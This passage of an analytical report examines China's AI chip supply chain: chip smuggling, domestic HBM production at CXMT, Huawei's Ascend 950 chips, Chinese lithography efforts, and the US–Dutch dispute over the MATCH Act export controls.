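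Two cases make up almost 90% of the known total. In the first, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. The indictment specifies that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. If none of them did, the known total would be about 40% lower.

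Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade statistics rarely match exactly, but this gap is very large.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said that no one was smuggling its chips into China. He was much less sure when he testified to Congress in December 2026, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that no company could stop smuggling by itself, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators from both parties asked about smuggling, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the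 Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

Smuggling weakens any policy that limits how much computing power China has, but it does little to help China make chips, because Huawei can't use a finished Nvidia processor as a component. The exception is smuggled memory, which Huawei can build into its own chips.

### How HBM works and why AI chips need it

To make HBM, a factory starts with wafers of ordinary DRAM dies and gives them vertical connections:

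1. It etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper.
2. It glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hair.
3. It cuts the wafer into dies and stacks them, joining the copper connections with tiny bumps of solder.
4. A packaging company mounts the finished stack beside the processor on a silicon interposer.

One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has the same chance of working, that chance must be about 96% for 70% of stacks to work. At 84% per layer, 25% of stacks work, and raising the rate to 90% would increase the yield to 43%. A manufacturer with a very low yield may therefore be closer to a good yield than it appears.

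AI chips need fast memory mainly because language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and stored data about the text so far. If a model uses 100 GB of weights for every token, a chip that reads 4 terabytes (TB) a second can go through them 40 times a second, so it can't write more than 40 tokens a second for one user, however fast it does arithmetic. At 1.6 TB a second, the limit is 16. The chip can serve several users each time it reads the weights, but it has to store separate data for each user's text.

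Reading a user's prompt, a stage called prefill, needs much less memory bandwidth per token because the chip can process many tokens together. Each second, Huawei's Ascend 950PR can do two quadrillion low-precision operations and read 1.6 TB from memory, or 1,250 operations per byte. At this precision a weight is half a byte and needs two operations per token, so each byte of weights provides four operations per token. If the chip handled one token at a time, it would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. With a prompt longer than about 310 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit and slow memory matters much less.

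### What the HBM rule covers

The December 2024 rule restricts sales of advanced HBM to any buyer in China. Patel and colleagues describe it as covering everything more advanced than HBM2E, a generation several years old. But Epoch AI says most of Samsung's shipments before the deadline were HBM2E. The rule probably covers HBM2E too, since Samsung and its customers would have had little reason to hurry if those sales were going to stay legal.

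Memory kept reaching China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues accused two of Samsung's distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, of sending China non-working chips with HBM attached, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. They thought the shipments had stopped by September 2025, after they made them public, but that there might be other routes. Epoch AI estimated from unusual rises in the two companies' revenue that the 2025 shipments contained enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs. It calls this estimate highly speculative, and revenue can rise for other reasons.

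The United States also restricts some of the equipment for making HBM, but the controls are patchy. A Chinese factory can't freely buy machines from the American company Lam Research to etch the vertical holes, but it can buy them from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Controls cover the machines that fill the holes with copper, but few apply to those that grind the wafers. Controls also restrict sales of the machines that South Korea's Hanmi makes for bonding the layers of newer HBM. Patel and colleagues think Chinese companies can work more slowly with older machines without adding much to the cost.

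In trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls, but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. This suggests that the Chinese government also saw memory as the most urgent shortage.

### CXMT's first HBM3E

In October 2026 CXMT was preparing to make HBM3E, two generations after HBM2E. It had sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E. One source expected it to cost more than comparable foreign memory. CXMT had also sent customers a second version meant to improve the yield.

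All of this came from two unnamed people, and CXMT didn't comment. The Tom's Hardware article *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* also reported that production was at an early stage, with mass production possible in 2027. Reuters put CXMT at least one generation behind in commercial HBM, because Samsung was already selling HBM4.

CXMT's customers have so little choice that it can start production at a yield of 20%, which a company with normal competition would hardly do. HBM from unofficial sources can cost several times the usual price. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%. One of them, Cambricon, then missed sales expectations as chips became harder to get, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

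CXMT is stronger in ordinary DRAM than in HBM. It was making about 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025, but very few were for HBM. SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI put its HBM production at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026. CXMT has hired engineers from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, and foreign toolmakers taught it parts of the manufacturing process. Chinese packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, are also developing ways to stack HBM dies and connect them vertically, so a rule aimed only at CXMT would miss part of the supply chain.

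In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about two million stacks of HBM in 2026, less than a sixth of what China had stockpiled from abroad. They also thought CXMT could probably make HBM3E that year, which was about right. Epoch AI expects somewhat more HBM in 2026, some of it from XMC, a smaller Chinese company. That estimate may be too high if HBM3E production had still not started by late October, unless CXMT was already making a lot of older HBM.

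### Huawei's memory without a named maker

Huawei has responded to the shortage by splitting its newest AI chip into two versions, the 950PR and 950DT, which use the same logic dies. The 950PR is for processing prompts and has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB a second, half that of the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks this memory is similar to LPDDR, a cheap, low-power kind of DRAM that CXMT already makes in large amounts. In a photograph said to show the chip, the memory seems to sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM, which supports Epoch AI's view.

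The 950DT is designed to generate text and needs faster memory. Huawei sells it with up to 144 GB of own-brand memory, HiZQ 2.0, which runs at 4 TB a second, but hasn't named the manufacturer. Epoch AI assumes the memory comes from CXMT and XMC, with some from smugglers. A version with 96 GB would use four stacks of 24 GB, each supplying 1 TB a second. Epoch AI thinks this requires HBM3 or better, so CXMT's new memory may be good enough even if it falls short of foreign HBM3E. But until someone takes a 950DT apart, the brand name is weak evidence that China can make such memory in quantity, because earlier Ascends that Huawei sold as its own contained foreign dies and memory.

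### What was left when the stocks ran down

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China would have no domestic AI chip industry without foreign HBM. They expected Chinese memory to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Their forecast was reasonable for chips with HBM. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese HBM would be enough for about 240,000 950DTs, though it used some of the same production figures. But their claim about the whole industry was too strong because they didn't allow for a chip like the 950PR. Epoch AI expects the 950PR to make up half of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and only about a third of the total to depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

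The 950PR is still a compromise, because it suits only one part of running a model. A data centre that uses it also needs chips with faster memory to generate the answers. Huawei plans to return to high-bandwidth memory for the chips on its roadmap through 2029, so it doesn't seem to regard slower memory as a lasting solution.

Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how fast Chinese production can grow. The company increased its output partly by using up components that it can't replace in the same quantity. Its 2026 output still uses some leftover memory, so 2027 may be the first year in which its output depends mainly on SMIC and CXMT, both of which will still be using foreign machines.

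## China's own chipmaking machines, 2022 to 2026

SMIC and CXMT still depend on foreign machines, but less than they did in 2022. Chinese toolmakers have progressed quickly in etching, cleaning and deposition (laying down thin films), but much more slowly in lithography. In 2026 a Chinese company began making immersion DUV machines in small numbers, and engineers in Shenzhen were testing an EUV prototype that had yet to produce a working chip.

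### Domestic machines in Chinese factories

The domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment has at least doubled since 2022, but it may be closer to a quarter than a third. China's semiconductor industry association put the share at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, five points above the government's target, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Yole Group, a market research firm, estimates 8% for 2021 and 23.2% for 2025 in *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*. Analysts cited by Nikkei thought the share had risen from about 10% to only 20–30%, according to TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026). The usual summary, a rise from about 10% to 35% in three years, seems to combine the analysts' starting figure with the association's 2025 figure, although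 Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* attributes both to the association.

The table breaks the figures down by type of machine. The domestic shares come from TrendForce's report, except those for cleaning and photoresist removal, which are analysts' estimates cited by Reuters. CSET calculated the world shares from toolmakers' revenue.

| Type of machine | Domestic share in China, 2025 | Chinese firms' share of world sales, 2019 to 2024 |
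|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | about 50% | up 17 points to 35% in dry stripping, one way of removing photoresist |
| Etching | over 40% | up 9 points to 11% in dry etching |
| Deposition | over 40% | from 2% to 7% |
| Polishing | no figure | up 8 points |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% | no figure |
| Lithography | 18% | almost unchanged |

CSET's data leave out machines that a conglomerate develops for its own use, so they may miss some of what companies linked to Huawei are building. The high figure for dry stripping is also due in large part to Mattson, an American company that the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought in 2016.

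There are large differences within each type. Chinese companies had about 10% of world sales in physical vapour deposition, but less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips. The 18% in lithography is mostly machines for older chips and for packaging. State-backed organisations placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, but these were worth only 850 million yuan (about $120 million) in total, roughly half the price of one ASML EUV machine. The average order was less than $300,000, so most were probably for parts or very simple machines.

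A chip factory needs every type of machine, so a Chinese factory could buy most of its equipment at home and still have to stop if it lost its Dutch lithography machines. A domestic share of 35% therefore doesn't mean that China is a third of the way to doing without foreign equipment.

### Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier

Naura, founded in 2001, is the largest Chinese toolmaker and sells machines for many steps, including etching, deposition and cleaning. Nikkei ranked it fifth in the world by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022. But TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* includes the American company KLA in a top five it describes as unchanged since 2024. The two rankings may count different products. Naura is still much smaller than the market leader, ASML, which made $27.5 billion in 2025. Naura took in 27 billion yuan, about $4 billion, in the first nine months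 of that year.

Two people told Reuters in December 2025 that Naura was testing etching machines on SMIC's 7 nm line, after they had worked at 14 nm. Success there would matter more than Naura's ranking, because a shortage of such equipment, not of lithography machines, had held back SMIC's 7 nm output in 2024. To help keep foreign equipment running, Naura also developed replacements for the parts that hold wafers in place inside Lam Research's machines, which Lam can no longer service.

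AMEC, founded in 2004 by an engineer who had worked at two leading American toolmakers, has got closer to the leading edge. By June 2026 it had installed more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines worldwide, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Nikkei reported that chipmakers use its etching machines to produce 5 nm chips. Chinese media reported only that one of its 5 nm machines had entered validation at TSMC, meaning that TSMC was checking it on its own production line. TSMC can buy from anyone, so an order from it would be better evidence of quality than one from a Chinese factory with few alternatives.

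SiCarrier is much younger and less open. It employs former Huawei engineers, and the Shenzhen government supports it. In March 2025, three months after the United States put it on the Entity List, SiCarrier showed about 30 machines for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair. Exhibiting a machine is no evidence that it works in a factory, but by September 2025 the company reportedly had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion).

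Part of this demand comes from an unpublished rule. Officials have told chipmakers that want to build or expand a factory to show that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Officials usually reject applications that fall short and would like the share to reach 100% eventually. A former Naura employee said that SMIC and other chipmakers used to prefer American equipment and hardly gave Chinese suppliers a chance, but that this changed when the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

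The rule probably does more for older chips than for AI chips. Officials relax it for advanced production lines, because Chinese companies don't yet make everything those lines need. A factory could also meet the rule by using Chinese machines for etching, cleaning and deposition while doing all its lithography on ASML machines.

The toolmakers' sales suggest that the 35% figure is too high. At the pace of their published results, Naura and AMEC would have had combined sales of about $6.5 billion in 2025, and the cleaning specialist ACM Research had sales of $0.9 billion. China spent $49.5 billion on equipment for wafer factories in 2024 and less in 2025. If the total fell to $40 billion, a 35% share would be $14 billion, so China's other toolmakers would have had to sell nearly as much as these three combined. A 23% share would be only about $9 billion.

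Some of the industry's leaders are less impressed by its progress than the figures might suggest. In February 2026, Wang, Bu and colleagues blamed the "small scale, dispersion, and weakness" of China's chip industry for wasteful competition between similar companies (*Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system*). The authors include the heads of Naura, of the memory maker YMTC and of the design software company Empyrean, as well as Wei Shaojun, the professor who questioned the goal of self-sufficiency in 2020. They also listed poor statistics among the industry's problems, which is another reason to be careful with the domestic share figures.

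China has more than 180 companies working on equipment for wafer factories, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026). Wang and colleagues wanted the government to pool money and people behind a Chinese equivalent of ASML. They thought that Chinese researchers had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, wafer stages and optics, but that combining these in one machine was still a problem to solve by 2030.

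They also complained that suppliers and their customers have no good way to work by trial and error. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies the lack of close feedback from factories as the critical barrier to good yields on advanced nodes. CSET made the same diagnosis in 2021. The 50% rule gets more Chinese machines into factories, but it can't make a chipmaker share its production data or have its engineers work on faults in a supplier's machines.

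### The first Chinese immersion machines

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine made by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022 and linked to SiCarrier. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool*, the machine can print 28 nm chips with single exposures, and SMIC could use multipatterning to make 7 nm or even 5 nm chips with it. As heise online's *7 nanometers* pointed out, SMIC wouldn't be able to print anything finer than it already could with its ASML machines. The Chinese machine would mainly be a replacement in case foreign governments stopped further sales or repairs.

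The Financial Times compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, which Tom's Hardware dates to 2008. The AI Futures Project puts the trial machine at about the level of ASML's 2007 models. The comparison with the NXT:1950i casts doubt on the claim about 7 nm, because that model could make chips down to 22 nm with double patterning, and ASML did not release the NXT:1980Di, which could make 7 nm chips, until 2015. The Chinese machine's ability to make 7 nm chips depends heavily on how accurately it can align its passes, and nobody has published a figure for that.

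The trial was still an advance, since Chinese chipmakers had until then avoided domestic lithography machines. Early results were reportedly promising, but new DUV machines usually need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for production, according to TrendForce. Yuliangsheng was aiming for 2027. It is unclear from the reports how many wafers SMIC had run or whether it was using the machine for difficult layers or easy ones.

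On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started to manufacture immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The next day Potkin (2026), of Reuters, identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which has no website and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, so it may be an early result of the pressure to combine China's scattered lithography projects.

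All of this comes from a few anonymous sources, only one of whom named Aishengna. Five machines is also a small number to call "mass production". According to Reuters' *China begins making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools, The Information reports*, the design still lagged behind ASML's in performance and reliability and needed more testing before mass production. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that factories were checking them. If so, Aishengna had finished the year's planned output by July, unless the five included test machines from Yuliangsheng, which had reportedly delivered three by late 2025.

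SMEE's record is a good reason to wait for printed wafers before believing claims about a new machine. In December 2023 one of its shareholders announced online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then promptly deleted the post. Two years later the science ministry ordered a lithography machine from SMEE with "800" in its model number, which started rumours that this was the 28 nm machine. It was probably a much simpler one. Its specifications are a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error (the misalignment between one printed pattern and another) of 15 nm. On a 7 nm chip, whose finest wires are about 20 nm wide, a 15 nm error would leave many of them touching their neighbours.

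ASML's best immersion machine has an overlay error of 2.5 nm and exposes 330 wafers an hour. Nobody has published either number for Aishengna's machine, or how often it breaks down. A factory might accept slow machines because it could buy more of them, but that wouldn't correct bad alignment.

ASML also makes far more machines. Aishengna's plans for 2026 and 2027 come to about 4% and 15% of the 131 immersion systems that ASML shipped in 2025. ASML's share price still fell about 10% in two days on the news, according to Sterling in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. But analysts at JPMorgan expected limited damage even in the medium term.

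ASML supplies the whole world, so its output is a poor guide to what the machines could do for China, though a good comparison for investors. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, or 45 a year, so 20 more would be a substantial addition. If each exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran half the time, 20 machines would make 720,000 exposures a month. At 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip, that would be enough for about 21,000 wafers a month, roughly the low estimate of SMIC's 7 nm output at the end of 2025. The speeds are assumptions, and the first machines may not be accurate enough for the finest layers. But they could print the coarser layers and free SMIC's ASML machines for the finest.

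The plan for 20 machines also depends on Japan. Many critical components still come from there, according to Tom's Hardware, and late deliveries held the 2026 plan to about five machines. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that most parts of Yuliangsheng's machine were Chinese, which could be true even if the parts that are hardest to make weren't. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. A Chinese machine would reduce the Dutch government's power over Chinese factories, but Japan could still stop production of the machine by withholding parts, or stop a factory from using it by withholding photoresist.

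### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said that the machine generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. It filled nearly a whole factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machines, which are about as big as a school bus, the engineers built theirs many times larger to get more power.

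The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes. Former ASML engineers built the prototype by working out how that company's machines operate. Many were born in China and had recently retired, and recruits worked under false names. A national programme to attract chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). The sources thought the prototype would have been nearly impossible without these people. CSET's experts similarly thought in 2021 that skilled people were the most important bottleneck.

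Many of the parts also came from abroad. The team took some from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and the graduates get a bonus if they succeed.

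Salvaged parts are good enough for an experiment, but a factory needs many identical machines and a steady supply of spares. The prototype shows that China has people who can assemble a working EUV light source and connect it to mirrors, but not that Chinese companies can make the parts. The optics are the weakest area, because the team has struggled to get anything like the mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML, each of which takes months to produce. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state research institute, made the machine operational by getting the light into the optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

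It is unclear whether the machine has printed anything. According to Tom's Hardware, it hasn't exposed a wafer. Reuters' sources said only that it hadn't produced working chips, so engineers may have printed test patterns. ASML's demonstration tools had made full-size test chips by 2008, which is more than the Shenzhen machine is known to have done. No one has reported the machine's speed, alignment accuracy or how long it can run without stopping.

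People outside the project disagree about what its parts are called. The AI Futures Project uses "Mount Everest" for SiCarrier's EUV project, while Tom's Hardware uses it for Yuliangsheng's DUV machine. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026, but no first-hand source has confirmed this. Another report described a Chinese prototype built around an intercepted light source from ASML's subsidiary Cymer, but the prototype has not produced any chips.

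### Power and efficiency of the light sources

Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress if its light source was reliable and powerful enough and did not produce too much contamination. He had no doubt that this was possible and thought the only question was how long it would take. Contamination matters because the tin that gives off the light can also coat the mirrors. Chinese groups have published some figures for power and efficiency, but much less about reliability or contamination.

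| Light source | Power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's 2010 prototype | 1 watt | no figure |
| ASML's production machines | about 600 watts | about 5.5% needed for commercial use |
| Zhao Yongpeng's group, Harbin | about 100 watts | no figure |
| Lin Nan's group | no figure | 3.42% |
| Langdao Silex, Shanghai, October 2026 | 15 watts | no figure |

Lin Nan worked on light sources at ASML until 2021 and now leads a team in China that produces EUV light by firing a solid-state laser at tin. With 3.42% of the laser's energy coming out as usable EUV light, the team would need about 7.3 kilowatts of laser power to produce 250 watts of EUV light, compared with 4.5 kilowatts at 5.5%, before any losses on the way to the wafer. A stronger laser could make up for the lower efficiency, but it would also produce more heat.

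Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses a laser-assisted electrical discharge to create the plasma. At ASML's ratio of two watts for each wafer an hour, the source's 100 watts would be enough for 50 wafers an hour, which would be slow but useful for a country with no other EUV machine. However, a source that reaches 100 watts in a laboratory may not sustain that power for weeks inside a lithography machine.

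In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex publicly showed a prototype EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it delivered 15 watts, about a fortieth of the power of ASML's production sources. If throughput scales with power, a machine using it could expose seven or eight wafers an hour. The company claimed that 90% of the source was Chinese, which would be a large improvement on using salvaged parts, but the other 10% could include the parts that are hardest to make. The source was still three to five years from mass production, and the main problems were power and long-term stability.

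The 100 watts, the 3.42% and the 90% come from three different groups, so they should not be read as the performance of a single light source. Nobody has shown that the Shenzhen prototype uses any of these groups' sources. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on a different source, which would produce EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference. It could in principle avoid using tin, but so far it is an academic project.

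Beijing wants the Shenzhen prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are for the first chips from a prototype, not production at commercial scale. ASML took 11 years to get from its first full-size test chips to commercial use, with mirrors from Zeiss and help from the world's best chipmakers. Chinese engineers can skip some of the dead ends that ASML explored, but they have barely begun research on EUV photoresist, which a factory would need as much as the machine.

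## Whether export controls lengthen or shorten the lead: the policy dispute of 2025 and 2026

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly since 2022, and people in Washington, The Hague and the chip industry disagree about whether export controls held China back or gave those toolmakers the customers they needed. In 2025 and 2026 the US government loosened its limits on AI chip exports, while Congress tried to tighten the limits on exports of chipmaking machines. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying chips that the United States had agreed to sell.

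### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its chip limits in October 2023. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's rated arithmetic throughput, but its memory is slightly faster, so it is good at generating text. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the chip.

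Chinese officials then made the H20 hard to buy. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security risks in the chip, and officials urged companies to avoid it. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to China if the US government got a quarter of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which officials consider such sales case by case instead of normally refusing them. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and about twice as fast as Huawei's strongest chip of 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks,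 the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to the sales.

Congress may now stop the administration from loosening export controls further. A measure in the annual defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Blackwell as one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case.

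Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that China should be able to buy earlier generations of American technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). But Chinese officials can refuse that dependence, as they did with the H20. Chips are also so scarce that Chinese designers can raise prices and still sell everything they make, so Nvidia's sales take little business from them. An H200 sold to China in 2026 probably added to its computing power more than it replaced a Huawei chip. Huang's argument would be stronger if Chinese designers had spare capacity and needed orders to pay for their next product.

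### The MATCH Act

The main proposal to stop sales of chipmaking machines to China is the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026 to close the gap between American rules and the looser Dutch and Japanese ones. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) complained that allies provide tools and servicing that American companies are not allowed to sell.

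The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) contains something close to a legal definition of a chokepoint. It covers equipment unless China or another "country of concern" can make it in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. Sufficient volume means 75% of those countries' current demand. Comparable quality means that a maker of advanced chips elsewhere would be as willing to use it as the market leader's product. Chinese immersion machines fall far short of the first condition. Aishengna's planned output for 2027 is less than half the number of DUV machines China has been importing each year.

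The bill names immersion DUV machines anyway, along with several other types of tool, including those that make the vertical connections in HBM. The United States would refuse licences to send them anywhere in China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. The bill would also block exports of a much wider range of goods to all factories belonging to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory maker YMTC and any Chinese toolmaker.

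Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to control their companies' machines itself. It could do so if a machine had any American content, or contained a chip presumably made with American technology. The 25% threshold for American content in 2018 had been too high to cover ASML's EUV machine.

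Freifeld, reporting for Reuters on 16 April, described a scaled-back version in the House of Representatives.

| | Senate bill | Scaled-back House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | countrywide ban | countrywide restriction |
| Cryogenic etching tools, used for memory | countrywide ban | no countrywide ban |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese factories | licence required, with a policy of refusal | licence required, with no policy of refusal |

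The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, and congressional leaders later agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators released the text on 8 December. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the act was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The South China Morning Post reported that the act also pressed allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories. On 9 December the defence bill was still waiting for final votes in both chambers.

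The Dutch government has objected mainly to another country making its export policy. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament much the same on 26 November. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reported that the government was working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

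The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, also called the bill unnecessary given the existing rules, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). But the Netherlands has limited sales of some immersion machines since 2023, so it doesn't object to such controls in principle. The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as the best way to align the allies' controls, and a bargain over which machines to block seems possible.

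China has backed its objections with regulations, issued in April 2026, that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with effects outside their own territory, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in Chinese state media. Foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions could face heavy penalties, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported. Obeying American law could therefore require ASML to break Chinese law.

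### What ASML sells to China

ASML's sales to China rose sharply after the United States began trying to restrict them, from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, according to the company's annual reports. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 14% to 36% over those years, then fell to nearly a third in 2025. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) put the share at about a fifth in December 2026.

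The rise was partly stockpiling before the Dutch controls took full effect, and the MATCH Act could cause another rush. At the recent average of 45 DUV machines a year, China would import about 18 in 150 days and 30 in 240 days even without a rush. If officials ask for the 90-day extension, the Senate bill requires them to explain what they have done about stockpiling, but it doesn't forbid sales in the meantime.

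The fall since 2024 has made a ban less costly for ASML. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China, but thought the company could make up most of them elsewhere. The AI boom has given it plenty of other customers. IO+ puts all of ASML's Chinese business at up to $9 billion. Servicing is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion of that, so the money at stake is mostly in new machines, though the argument about Chinese competition is largely about existing ones.

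### Do controls create customers for Chinese toolmakers?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. He has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but his reasoning is sound. A chipmaker that can't buy from ASML has to test Chinese machines and report their faults, which few chipmakers were willing to do before 2022.

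*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) takes the argument further. The writer, an anonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, thinks selling China some immersion machines would keep Chinese rivals out of the market permanently. As evidence, the writer points to Nikon, which can't get its immersion machines into advanced factories even though the writer considers them as good as ASML's. On this view, the United States has plenty of time, because the chips China can make with its present machines will gradually become obsolete.

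John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing "will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, each sale adds to China's chip output without preventing this. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without such tools China couldn't make its own chips and probably wouldn't be able to "for years to come".

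Moolenaar is right that China wanted its own machines long before the main controls. Rhodium Group also thinks that China's policies are steadily pushing foreign suppliers out of its market. But despite this ambition, the toolmaker SMEE didn't get many orders while SMIC could get Dutch machines.

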